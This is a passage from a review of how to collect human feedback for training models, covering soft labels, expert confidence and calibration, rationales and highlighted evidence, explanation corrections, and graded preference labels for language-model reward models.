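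Only part of the benefit seems to come from the probabilities themselves, and much of it may come from letting people name a second class at all. The researchers simulated a simpler request by keeping each person's top two classes and giving them equal weight. With a training method that drew one person's answer at a time, cross-entropy was 1.30 without the probabilities and 1.28 with the complete answers, a difference well within the margin of error. The gap was larger on the new dataset's own labels, at 2.45 without the probabilities and 2.36 with the complete answers.

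### Better probabilities without better answers

When several people relabel an image, they may correct a wrong label as well as reveal doubt. Pavlovic and colleagues separated the two effects. They showed 480 people images of handwritten numbers and asked them to mark each digit from 0 to 9 as "yes", "no" or "unsure". About six people judged each image. Some images came from MNIST, a standard collection of real handwriting. Others were artificial blends of two digits, and a model assigned their probabilities.

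Training on the new majority label shows the effect of relabelling, and switching to the soft label shows the further effect of including people's doubt. The table gives results for MNIST images on which people's answers varied, with the majority-label result first in each pair and the soft-label result second.

| Network | Accuracy | KL divergence from people's answers | Brier score on original labels |
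|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 61.5% → 62.4% | 1.54 → 1.03 | 0.61 → 0.58 |
| Two hidden layers | 60.0% → 64.9% | 1.48 → 0.99 | 0.61 → 0.55 |
| LeNet, a small image network | 73.7% → 76.6% | 1.66 → 0.67 | 0.45 → 0.37 |

The simplest network became hardly more accurate, but its probabilities moved much closer to people's. That is partly expected, since it had been trained to copy them. The last column is a fairer test, because the original MNIST labels record what the writer meant to write. The soft labels improved the probabilities there too, though by less.

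The blended digits showed that a model's uncertainty can be a poor substitute for a person's. On about a third of them, the class most people chose differed from the one the model had rated most likely. LeNet trained on the model's probabilities matched the model's labels on 88% of the disputed blends, but matched people's labels on only 56%. More advanced ways of generating labels might do better.

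Pavlovic and colleagues also tried counting "unsure" as half a "yes" and as a full "yes", and the results were nearly the same. As with the photographs, the system gained from learning which classes people found plausible, and a finer measure of their doubt added little.

### Doubt, disagreement, ambiguity and ignorance

Many datasets described as containing human uncertainty record only disagreement. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) trained models on either the full spread of votes or the majority vote alone. The tasks used ambiguous photographs, judgements of politeness, and judgements of whether one sentence follows from another. Training on the full spread left accuracy unchanged on the first two tasks and raised it from 51.8% to 55.3% on the third. It reduced KL divergence by 32%, 16% and 13% respectively. The paper gives the average reduction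 as 32%, but its own figures average about 20%. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) likewise found that preserving disagreement need not improve classification, though it can bring a model's probabilities closer to the spread of human labels.

A person's own doubt often goes together with disagreement among people. Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (*How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, 2022) studied 102 radiologists who read mammograms and 13 clinicians who read X-rays of the lower spine. Each person judged the same images twice, months apart, without seeing anyone else's opinion. The radiologists typically changed their answer on 21% of the images and the spine readers on 13%. When colleagues disagreed more about an image, each expert was less confident about it and more likely to change their answer the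 second time.

Their explanation is that an expert notices a sample of the clues in an image and sides with the majority of them. On a second reading, the expert notices a new sample. If all experts are alike and a share *P* of them get the case right, the chance that an expert gives different answers on the two readings is 2*P*(1 − *P*). This is 48% when 60% of experts are right and 18% when 90% are. It is also 18% when only 10% are right, because the clues then lead nearly everyone to the same wrong answer.

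In this account, a person's confidence reflects how clearly the evidence points to one answer, even if that answer is wrong. A system can therefore use confidence ratings to identify borderline images, but not mistakes that most experts share. The account may also explain why six people who state their uncertainty can replace 51 who vote, since each person's uncertainty partly predicts how much the group would disagree.

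A person can also be 60% sure for two different reasons. If a branch hides a bird's tail in a photograph, no expert can be certain of the tail's shape, and only another photograph would help. If the tail is visible but the person doesn't know the species, a better expert would help. The number is the same in both cases, so a system deciding what to do next should also ask whether a specialist could answer from the same image.

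The distinction matters for training because a model should reproduce the doubt in an ambiguous case but not an annotator's ignorance. *Multi-View Knowledge Distillation from Crowd Annotations for Out-of-Domain Generalization* (Wright and Augenstein, 2022) compared soft labels from crowds with single labels from experts on language tasks, testing the models on text from new sources. Soft labels did better for judging whether one sentence follows from another and for finding causal claims in medical writing, but the experts' single labels were best for tagging parts of speech. A word usually has a correct part of speech that a linguist can identify, so the crowd's disagreement on that task was probably mostly error.

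### Doubt about one part of a case

An expert may be sure of some features of an image and unsure of others. Concept-based models can use answers about individual features because they first estimate features that people can name, such as a fracture or the colour of a wing, and then predict the class from those estimates. A person can overwrite any estimate, and the model recalculates its prediction.

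Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, tested what happens when the person correcting a model is uncertain. They trained models on features marked as present or absent, then gave them probabilities between the two. On chest X-rays and pictures of digits to be added up, even a little simulated uncertainty made human corrections much less useful. Training on uncertain features made the models more robust, but too much uncertainty did harm.

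The form of the answer also caused problems. In a standard collection of bird photographs, annotators had marked their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". The researchers had to choose a number for "probably", and their choice sometimes changed the accuracy of the final species prediction dramatically. They also had to guess which alternatives the annotator had in mind. Someone who says a beak is "probably" dagger-shaped may think it could be pointed but not rounded. Spreading the doubt over every shape made the corrections less useful.

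To avoid such guesses, the researchers asked 89 people to set a bar for each plausible value of 28 features, for two birds each. This produced 4,984 detailed answers, but the models still handled them poorly. Some answers corrected a wrong species prediction, while others made a correct prediction wrong. One likely reason is that the person's probability replaces the model's estimate. If the model is correctly 95% sure of a wing colour and a hesitant person enters 60%, the system loses information. Deferral has the same weakness, which a system could avoid by combining the two estimates.

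### Sets of plausible answers

People can also express doubt by listing the answers they cannot rule out. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* proves that the best way to refine such a list uses two thresholds. The paper's algorithm keeps an answer the person proposed unless the model rates it very unlikely, and adds an answer the person left out only if the model rates it likely enough. It sets the thresholds using past cases with known answers, so that it rarely discards a right answer and recovers a chosen share of those the person missed.

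On photographs blurred by heavy noise, the human sets always held two classes and included the right one 80% of the time. The combined sets included it 90% of the time and averaged 1.49 classes, while the model's own sets averaged 1.65 classes at the same 90% rate. In a test on synthetic patient records with GPT-5 as the model, combining raised how often two-diagnosis sets included the right diagnosis from 87% to 93% and reduced their average size from 1.95 to 1.65.

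The researchers built the sets themselves instead of asking people to write them, using the most common crowd votes for photographs and a rule-based diagnostic system for patients. The photograph sets were always the same size, so they could not show that a person found one image harder than another. The paper also tested sets with only one class, which amount to a label. On less noisy photographs, combined sets that started from one human answer contained the correct class 97.6% of the time and averaged 1.43 classes. Starting from two answers raised these figures to 98.3% and 1.77. The results show that a person's input helps, but not that a set is better than a label.

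### How well do experts judge their own certainty?

Doctors' probability estimates can be far from what the evidence supports. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, 414 physicians estimated how likely a disease was in several described patients. Their median estimate for breast cancer before any test was 10%, while the evidence supported 0.2%. A system that used the 10% unadjusted would be wrong by a factor of 50. If doctors exaggerate consistently, the system can use past cases to correct their estimates.

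It is a worse problem if people are equally confident in their right and wrong answers, because no correction to their confidence can then separate the two. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* reports this pattern in a survey that asked clinicians to interpret statistics such as vaccine efficacy. Statistics is outside most clinicians' main expertise, so they may be better at judging how accurate their own diagnoses are. Some of the apparent overconfidence in diagnosis may also come from asking for only one answer. *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* notes that residents who could give only one diagnosis may have had the correct one in mind as their second choice.

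The crowd workers who judged birds gave probabilities that were too extreme at both ends, and their most common answers were 0 and 100. Most workers were reasonably calibrated overall, but many correct zeros for rare features, such as purple plumage, made their calibration look better than it was.

Feedback is a common remedy for poor calibration. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 125 medical interns to three groups, and 116 finished. All diagnosed 20 chest X-rays. The first group got no feedback, the second learned whether each answer was right, and the third also got the correct diagnosis with an explanation. Everyone then diagnosed 10 new X-rays without feedback.

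| Feedback | Accuracy | Average confidence | Fit between confidence and accuracy (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 57% | 0.05 |
| Right or wrong | 65% | 64% | 0.12 |
| Right or wrong, with explanation | 68% | 64% | 0.19 |

Interns without feedback were overconfident by about 8 points, while those who received feedback were barely overconfident. This was mainly because their accuracy was higher, so they may have become better at reading X-rays without becoming better at judging themselves. Even in the best group, confidence matched accuracy only weakly. Feedback did not improve the match on difficult X-rays, although the test included only two of those.

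Other remedies target confidence directly. *Thinking without knowing* describes giving each person a graph of how often they had been right at each level of confidence, with about a minute of explanation. Someone might learn that their "100%" answers were right 85% of the time. The paper reports that similar feedback had reduced overconfidence in earlier studies. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) compares this kind of feedback, given both during and after the task, with two exercises: considering the opposite answer, and treating one's confidence as a bet.

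### Where confidence helps most

Knowing the expert's confidence improves a decision most when the model is about as reliable as the expert's average answer, as in the example of the doctor who is right on 99% of some images and 81% of others. For the expert who is right on 98% of sure answers and 62% of unsure ones, knowing which answers are sure raises accuracy from 80% to 89% if the model is 80% confident and equally accurate on both halves. The gain is only 1.5 points if the model is 95% confident, and there is no gain if it is 60% confident.

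An unsure answer can also be a reason to ask again. Litvinova and colleagues suggest that experts take a second look at cases they are unsure about and keep whichever answer they are more confident in. When an expert's two readings conflicted, keeping the more confident one was more accurate than choosing at random, for both mammograms and spine images. A second look at a confident answer is rarely worth the time, because the expert will probably repeat it.

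Training on soft labels helps mostly on cases that people find ambiguous. Soft labels cut LeNet's KL divergence by more than half on MNIST digits that people disagreed about, but left it almost unchanged, at 0.18, on digits that everyone labelled the same way. A project could collect quick labels first, then ask people how sure they are only where those labels conflict or the model is unsure.

Asking people how sure they are is also more useful when few people are available, as with rare diseases that only a handful of specialists can recognise. With many annotators, most of the ambiguity already shows in their votes. Collins and colleagues trained networks on photographs with one annotator per image, then tested them on images altered slightly to mislead the networks. The loss was 19.2 with single labels and 12.6 with soft labels.

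## Does it help to ask experts for their reasons?

A confidence rating helps a system decide how much to trust a label, but it doesn't show which features of the case led the expert to that label. A model trained only on labels has to infer those features from many examples, and can infer the wrong ones. Asking experts for their reasons is one way to prevent this. Researchers have mostly studied using these reasons to train models for later cases, not to help decide the current one.

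### Two rules that fit every label

Suppose a hospital trains a model on ten chest X-rays. The emergency department's machine prints a marker in the corner of each image it takes, and all the patients with a pneumothorax came through that department.

| Images | Thin line near the top of the lung | Marker in the corner | Doctor's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Yes | Yes | Pneumothorax |
| 6 to 10 | No | No | Healthy |

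One rule diagnoses a pneumothorax whenever there is a thin line, and another does so whenever there is a marker. Both rules fit all ten labels. In a hospital whose machines print no markers, the second rule would miss every pneumothorax.

If the two rules start out equally likely, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which is right. Another label on an image with both features, or with neither, doesn't reduce that uncertainty, because the rules agree on such images. A doctor who says "I went by the line" provides the full bit, or about half of it if doctors name the wrong feature 10% of the time.

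A label can also distinguish the rules if the image has a line but no marker, or a marker but no line. If 1 image in 100 is like that, labelling 50 more randomly chosen images has only about a 40% chance of including one. Active learning could find such an image sooner, but only if the model's prediction for it is uncertain, and a model that already relies on the marker may make a wrong prediction with high confidence. Reasons are most useful when the images that would distinguish the rules are rare, missing or hard for active learning to find. Reasons can also rule out many alternatives at once. If ten features always occur together and only one matters, naming it provides 3.3 bits of information, while a yes-or-no label provides at most one.

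Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, tested this idea on simple drawings of foxes with triangular heads and cats with round heads. Some models learned from labels alone, while others also received a small square marking the part of the head that distinguished the two animals. The researchers then tested the models on plain triangles and circles, where only the intended rule works.

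| Training drawings | Accuracy with labels only | Accuracy with labels and marked regions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58.7% | 77.2% |
| 100 | 62.3% | 81.3% |
| 500 | 76.4% | 89.0% |
| 1,000 | 84.6% | 91.6% |

Fifty drawings with marked regions were about as useful as 500 with labels alone. The advantage of marking regions shrank from 18.5 points to 7 as the number of drawings grew. The conditions were favourable to marking, since one short rule classifies every drawing perfectly and the marks are always correct.

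### Marked words and image regions

A system can use marked evidence in at least two ways. The simpler one is to make extra training examples from it. The system crops the image to the region around the thin line, keeps the same label, and trains on the crop. The marker rule no longer fits the training data, because the crop shows a pneumothorax without a marker.

The other way is to add a penalty to the training loss:

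*L* = *L*<sub>label</sub> + λ*L*<sub>reasons</sub>.

The first term measures errors on the labels. The second measures the mismatch between the regions the expert marked and the regions that influence the model's output, and λ sets how much the mismatch counts. On the ten X-rays, both rules have a label loss of zero, but the marker rule also incurs a mismatch penalty, so training should favour the line rule.

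However, the penalty depends on an estimate of which pixels influence the model, and training can improve that estimate without changing the model's decisions much. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested for this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and trained models to recognise the clothing. They also added misleading cues that matched the right answer in up to 95% of the training pictures: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole picture. In the main test, the cues no longer matched the answer.

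Training with everything except the clothing masked raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. Penalties on the model's explanations raised it by at most 1.6 points, although they moved the explanations up to 14 points closer to the clothing. A hospital that checked only the highlighted regions could therefore conclude that a model had stopped using the marker when the model had barely changed.

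Masking worked best against the corner square and strongly misleading backgrounds, which it could remove without touching the clothing. It was less effective against the tint, which also covered the clothing. When the training pictures contained no misleading cue, none of the methods helped noticeably. The researchers used exact outlines of each item, but real experts' marks would be rougher.

Tao and Shokri also found that an older penalty method rarely beat training on labels alone. With 100 drawings, it scored 60.6%, against 62.3% for labels alone. They suggest that the two parts of the loss can pull the model's weights in opposite directions. Their own method alternates between training the whole network on the labels and adjusting one added layer so that the features it extracts from the full image resemble those from the marked region alone.

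Results for text are just as uneven. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) trained four small language models on 14 classification tasks, with and without a penalty based on highlighted words. The penalty acted on the models' attention weights, which control how much each word contributes as a model processes a text. It improved average performance in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task, about what you would expect if highlights made no difference. The improvement was consistent across repeated runs in only about ten combinations.

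One of those ten was substantial. BERT, an older language model, learned to recognise sentences containing an argument. With highlights, its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, rose by 14% on topics absent from the training data and by 1% on familiar topics. This fits the X-ray example, because a model that relies on one topic's words will fail on another topic. But the other three models showed no such gain on new topics.

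Kamp and colleagues found that a common test of highlights, called sufficiency, did not reliably predict whether the highlights would improve training. The test compares a model's confidence on the full text with its confidence on the highlighted words alone. If the two are close, the highlights seem to contain the evidence the model needs.

### Highlights or more labels?

Experts could use the time they spend highlighting evidence to label more cases instead. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*, using cancer pathology reports that a model had to sort by which of 69 possible sites in the body the cancer began in. Specialists had highlighted the words that supported the diagnosis, and the researchers added each highlighted passage to the training data as a separate example.

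| Training data | Accuracy, basic model | Accuracy, improved model |
|---|---|---|
| 87,252 reports | 88.5% | 90.0% |
| The same reports and 96,679 highlights | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| The same reports and 96,679 other reports | 90.3% | 90.8% |

For the basic model, additional reports raised accuracy by 1.8 points and highlights raised it by 0.3, a difference small enough to be chance. The improved model gained 0.8 points from additional reports and 0.4 from highlights. Metzner and colleagues recommend labelling more reports if the goal is accuracy.

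The highlights apparently added so little because the reports contained enough other evidence of the cancer's origin for a model with tens of thousands of examples to learn from. In another experiment, the researchers deleted the highlighted words, about 4% of a typical report, and trained on the rest. The basic model still reached 88.1% and the improved one 90.0%. Training on the highlights alone gave only 80.1% and 78.0%.

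The experiment may understate the value of highlights for two reasons. The specialists were checking reports that existing software had classified with high confidence, so many of the diagnoses may have been easy to learn. The test reports also came from the same three cancer registries as the training reports. If the model had learned a misleading cue from one registry's paperwork, the cue would still have worked in the test. Dembinsky and colleagues found that some models that relied less on a misleading cue lost accuracy when the cue still matched the answer, although they gained accuracy when it didn't.

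Small numbers of highlights gave erratic results. The researchers added 100, 500 or 1,000 highlights for each of ten common cancer sites. For kidney cancer, the basic model's F1 score was 0.52 without highlights, 0.55 with 500 and 0.43 with 1,000. One possible cause is that a few short fragments look so unlike full reports that they act as noise.

### Named features

Asking an expert to name the features that matter can cost less than asking for marks on every case, because one answer may apply to all of them. Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, taught a robot nine spatial concepts, such as "near", "above" and "upright", using labelled scenes from a simulator. For each concept, the robot could also ask three questions:

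- Does the concept concern a single object?
- Does it depend on the objects' absolute positions or on their positions relative to each other?
- Do the objects' sizes matter?

The answers determined which inputs the robot kept. For example, whether a mug is upright does not depend on the object next to it, so the robot could ignore all inputs about the second object. The three answers considerably sped up learning on all nine concepts, both when the robot chose scenes at random for labelling and when the person arranged the scenes.

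The researchers simulated the person's answers from the correct definition of each concept. They also knew the concepts when they wrote the questions, which a designer may not know. To test the effect of mistakes, they flipped labels. A mistaken answer about a feature could do more damage than a flipped label, because it removes an input that the robot needs for every later scene.

Named features can also help a system learn what a person wants. A reward function represents this by giving higher scores to outcomes the person prefers. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) used mushrooms with six features, including colour, shape and weight, and scored each mushroom by adding up the scores of its features. Comparing two mushrooms shows which one a person prefers, but not whether colour or weight decided it. The researchers therefore also asked which mushroom was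 better on each feature and which features had mattered to the choice.

They treat any feature the person doesn't mention as irrelevant to that choice. Suppose someone prefers mushroom A to mushroom B and mentions only colour and shape. The system creates a second pair in which A and B have swapped weights, and assumes that the person would still prefer A. Let *r* be A's advantage from colour and shape, and *u* its advantage from weight, with the other features equal. The original pair requires *r* + *u* > 0, and the swapped pair requires *r* − *u* > 0. Together they require

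*r* > |*u*|.

Weight can therefore never have more influence than colour and shape for these two mushrooms. For any given *r*, the usual training loss for comparisons, taken over the two pairs, is lowest when *u* is zero, so training pushes the influence of weight towards zero. If a person leaves four features unmentioned, one answer can generate up to 15 extra comparisons.

In simulations, this method learned accurate reward functions from fewer comparisons than the standard approach. Its advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered. A study with 36 people gave similar results, and those who described the important features did not report significantly more frustration than those who only compared mushrooms. With 12 people in each group, though, the study could easily have missed a real difference in effort.

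A bigger limitation is that the researchers gave participants a reward function and taught them to calculate scores from it, so they knew exactly which features mattered. People expressing their own tastes often know less about what drives their choices. They may also leave out a feature because it seems obvious. For example, a doctor who mentions only the thin line on an X-ray may still consider the patient's age relevant.

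### Corrections to the model's explanation

A system can show an expert its own reasons and ask for corrections, instead of asking for reasons from scratch. *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* (Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso, 2020) describes the usual procedure. The model chooses a case and shows its prediction, along with the features that most influenced it. The expert supplies the right label and points out features that should not have counted. The system then turns the correction into a penalty or new examples. If a doctor objects to the corner marker, for instance, the system can make copies of the X-ray with different markers, or none, and give them all the same label.

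*Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) reviews 15 studies of such corrections for text. In one, by Ribeiro and colleagues, crowd workers saw which words had influenced a model's classification of ten newsgroup posts and picked out the irrelevant words. The researchers deleted those words from the training data and retrained the model. The model did better on new text after each of three rounds.

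Simple models allow more direct changes. In another study from the review, when a person said a word supported one class, the system raised the word's weight by 20% for that class and lowered it by 20% for the other. The results were good, but nobody has shown that 20% is the right amount. A correction that fixes one case can make the model worse on others, so the review recommends showing people the overall effect of a correction and letting them undo it.

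People can only correct the explanations they see. Popordanoska and colleagues show this with artificial data in which a rare class forms 25 separate clusters. A model that has found a few of these clusters keeps selecting points near their edges, where its predictions are uncertain. Its predictions and explanations there soon look good, but it still misclassifies the undiscovered clusters with high confidence. They propose showing the expert a summary of the whole model and letting the expert choose the next case. This found more of the missing clusters in tests with simulated experts.

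People can make simple corrections well. In two experiments with 713 participants, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, showed people blurred photographs with a box that supposedly marked the face a model had detected. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. Their corrections were generally accurate, and seeing most of the model's errors early rather than late made little difference. But anyone can recognise a face, and each photograph had one right answer, so the task was much easier than deciding which shadow on an X-ray matters.

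### Free text

Free text is the most flexible form, because an expert can mention things no designer thought to ask about. A doctor might write that the patient had surgery on that lung last month, which no mark on the image could convey. But free text is hard to turn into something a model can use.

Language models can take such reasons directly as input. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) gave four models prompts with a few solved examples, with or without written explanations of the answers. Explanations often improved accuracy on classification tasks, but the results for mathematics varied by model and by who or what had written the explanation. The models were somewhat robust to explanations attached to the wrong examples, though correct matching seemed to contribute to the gains.

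People had written explanations for two of the six datasets, which tested common sense and whether one sentence follows from another. A separate language model, given the correct answers, wrote explanations that were competitive with the human ones. Someone still had to supply those answers, so for questions that general knowledge can explain, a project could ask people for labels and have a language model write the reasons. This wouldn't work for last month's surgery unless the model had the patient's records.

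Free-text reasons are also difficult to combine across people, because a system can't average them as it can votes. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) reports that annotators who choose the same label may reach it by different reasoning, although the study included only a few people. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) describes eight annotators who differed in how much detail they gave and how they tied their reasons to the text.

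Highlights are easier to combine, and differences between people can be useful. On a hate-speech task, Kamp and colleagues mostly got better results by training on all the words highlighted by any annotator than by training only on those highlighted by every annotator, so a person working alone may mark too few words.

### What people give when asked

In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) studied the feedback people give with little guidance. Participants helped train a model to predict whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year, using details such as age, occupation and marital status. One group saw the model's predictions with a chart showing how much each detail had contributed, and could comment on the chart.

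This group wrote 258 comments over 480 trials. About 45% contained no usable feedback, often because they only expressed agreement or disagreement. In 81 of the other 142, people asked the model to give a feature more or less weight. They typically mentioned just one feature, and they didn't say how much to change its weight, as in "marital status should be weighted somewhat less". Some adjusted the same feature's weight slightly in case after case.

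Ghai and colleagues conclude that natural feedback is incremental, incomplete and imprecise. This is a problem for methods that expect a full list of relevant features, especially those that treat unmentioned features as irrelevant. For example, someone who objects to the weight a model gives marital status has said nothing about age or occupation. A system should respond to such a comment by adjusting the model slightly in the direction the person wants, then show the result and ask again.

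The chart also influenced what people talked about. Participants who saw only the model's prediction commented mostly on occupation. Those who saw the chart commented on a wider range of features, but only one person suggested a feature that the chart didn't show. Corrections may therefore be good for finding features that a model uses wrongly but poor for finding information it lacks. An open question such as "What else did you consider?" would be better for finding missing information.

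Explanations can also distort the answers. Ghai and colleagues found signs that people anchored on the model's judgement, a particular risk early in training, when the model is often wrong. One remedy they suggest is to ask for the person's own judgement first. The explanations also made the task more mentally demanding for participants with experience of AI, and less satisfying for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

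Asking only for labels also has drawbacks for the people who give them. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cite studies in which people disliked constantly being asked for labels and wanted to contribute more than labels. In one, participants who could only confirm or correct a label called their own feedback inadequate. People were most frustrated when they could see an explanation but not respond to it. Ghai and colleagues cite experiments with robots in which people were more receptive to questions about features than to other questions, and thought the robots that asked about features were more intelligent.

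People who are willing to give reasons may not give accurate ones, and their willingness may not last. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts and lay people could correct the features a model had identified in each case, but they made fewer corrections over time. Boredom may explain part of the decline, but lay people still made more corrections when the features were wrong, so they had not simply stopped paying attention.

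### When the question is worth asking

The case for asking experts for their reasons is strongest when labels are scarce and several rules fit them. Small numbers of highlights did not reliably help in the cancer-report experiment, but that is consistent with this pattern because the model already had more than 87,000 labelled reports. A hospital with 50 images of a rare disease is closer to the situation Tao and Shokri tested, although its images would be far more complicated than drawings of cats and foxes.

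Reasons are also useful when a misleading cue is common in the training data but will be unreliable later, for instance when a model trained at one hospital will be used at another. They help only if the expert can point to the real evidence or name the cue. A doctor can easily point to a corner marker, but a slight difference in contrast between two machines affects the whole image, and the doctor may not notice it. If a designer already knows about the marker, cropping it out of every image is simpler than asking doctors about it.

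When context is missing, the expert's reason contains a fact that is absent from the model's input. Neither more labels of the same kind nor a penalty on the model's explanations can supply that fact. The system has to store it as a new input, such as a field for recent surgery, and collect it for later patients too. The fact may also change the current patient's diagnosis immediately, which is probably the best reason to ask for free text before a decision. The experiments described here tested training instead.

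Asking experts for labels is better than asking for reasons when labels are plentiful, future cases will resemble past ones, and the model can find the evidence by itself. Labels are also better when experts can recognise a pattern but can't explain how, because a made-up reason could steer the model away from a useful feature.

A system can get most of the benefit without asking for reasons on every case. Tao and Shokri point out that training repeatedly on the same data can produce models with similar accuracy that disagree on many individual cases. A hospital could use such disagreements to find images where its labels don't determine which rule to apply, and ask a doctor about one or two of them. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) also names the feature it is unsure about.

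## Which forms of feedback help most in training language models?

Language model developers mostly ask annotators to compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. A model produces far more replies during training than people could read, so developers use the annotators' choices to fit a reward model, which can score any reply. The language model then learns to write replies that score highly.

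### What a choice between two replies leaves out

Most reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If replies A and B have scores *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If three people in four prefer A, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

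Most pairs of replies get only one label. If the reward model were trained on that label alone, a choice of reply A would push the gap between the two replies' rewards up without limit. The gap stays finite because the same model also has to fit thousands of other comparisons. Its size therefore depends on how the model generalises, because the annotator gave no information about it.

Even many votes on the same pair of replies wouldn't show how much the difference between them matters. Nearly everyone prefers a reply without a spelling mistake to the same reply with one, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives both pairs the same large gap in score. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training method that uses only such choices can always find the best available model. Suppose one candidate model corrects a medical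 error, worth 100 units to the developer, and another improves the style of two other replies, worth 0.2 units each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although its improvements are worth 0.4 units in total and the first model's is worth 100.

Trade-offs of this kind are common in ordinary training. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out comparisons through one training run and found that the loss on 27% of them ended higher than it began, even though the overall loss fell.

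To measure how strongly people preferred one reply to another, Whitfill and Slocum asked five people what they would pay to replace one with the other, and collected more than 25,000 answers. They rescaled each person's answers and trained a model to match the gap between its scores for two replies to the stated amount. On held-out pairs, its squared error in predicting these amounts was 56% lower than that of a model trained only on which reply people chose. That test gives the model trained on amounts an advantage, but Whitfill and Slocum also report higher scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts. The amounts may be rough, because nobody had to pay them.

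A choice between two responses also doesn't record the annotator's reason. Someone who prefers response A may have noticed a false statement in B or may just like A's layout. A reward model can therefore learn a wrong rule that still predicts the choice, just as the model diagnosing pneumothorax could use the corner marker instead of the line.

### "Slightly better" and "much better"

Many projects ask annotators how strongly they prefer one reply over another, but developers don't always use the answers. The team behind Llama 3, Meta's language model, collected four levels of preference. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) points out that the team then treated the top two levels as identical and discarded every comparison at the other two.

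Other developers have built the levels into training with hand-picked numbers. When training Llama 2, for example, Meta tried subtracting 3 from the gap in scores for "significantly better" and 2 for "better", so that a stronger preference required a larger gap. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaces such numbers with ordinal regression, which divides the possible gaps into ranges, one for each level of preference, and learns the thresholds between them together with the scores.

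Suppose the learned thresholds are 0.5 and 2 on the side that favours A. Gaps from 0.5 to 2 then correspond to "slightly better" and gaps above 2 to "much better". People are inconsistent, so the method gives every label some probability at every gap. If *s* is the gap and σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*t*</sup>),

P(slightly better) = σ(2 − *s*) − σ(0.5 − *s*)

P(much better) = σ(*s* − 2).

The table shows how hard one label pushes the gap up or down during training, measured by the slope of the label's log-probability.

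| Current gap | "Better" (plain choice) | "Slightly better" | "Much better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.88 |
| 1.25 | +0.22 | 0 | +0.68 |
| 3 | +0.05 | −0.66 | +0.27 |

A "slightly better" label fits best at a score gap of 1.25, halfway between its thresholds, and it pulls larger gaps back down. A "much better" label keeps pushing the gap up, and at 1.25 it pushes three times as hard as a plain choice. With plain choices, pairs with these two labels would get the same push.

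Afsharrad and colleagues tested the method on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public collections in which people compared replies on a seven-level scale. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 with the levels made 282 errors on RewardBench, a set of comparisons with agreed answers, while one trained only on which reply people preferred made 433. They also report that the errors were 87% smaller on average, but that figure is hard to interpret because the two models may score replies on different scales.

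Ordinal regression's advantage over hand-picked numbers was less consistent. Its best version had the highest average in 7 of 12 combinations of benchmark, dataset and model. Using the strength of preference at all may therefore matter more than how a developer uses it. Fine distinctions may not matter much either, since moving every label by one level hardly changed the results. Afsharrad and colleagues attribute this to the learned thresholds, which can adjust for a consistent bias. But the result also fits the earlier experiments with photographs and handwritten digits, where a finer measure of people's doubt added little.

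### Why a finer scale could help

Liu and colleagues explain the benefit of graded answers in terms of noise. They turn each label into a number *Z*, which is 1 for "better", 0 for "worse" and 0.5 for "the same". Their one assumption is that the labels are unbiased:

E[*Z*] = the share of all people who prefer A.

Suppose 80% of annotators choose A over B when they must pick one. Scoring A as 1 and B as 0 gives an average of 0.8. If annotators can also answer "the same", scored as 0.5, 60% might say A is better and 40% "the same", which also averages 0.8. The variance is 0.16 for the forced choices but only 0.06 for the three-level answers, so averaging three of these answers is as reliable as averaging eight forced choices.

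With unlimited data, every scale that satisfies the assumption leads to the same reward model, so finer scales help only because real data are limited. Even then, a finer scale that satisfies the assumption may not help. For example, if annotators never choose "the same", their answers still average 0.8 but are as noisy as before.

Annotators also need to know what "slightly better" means. Liu and colleagues suggest telling them that it means 75% of people would prefer the reply, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.1. This defines the strength of a preference by how many people share it, so annotators have to predict what other people would prefer. Correcting a spelling mistake would then count as a strong preference because almost everyone agrees on it, even though few people would think it matters much. A developer who wants to know which errors matter most has to ask about importance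 instead.

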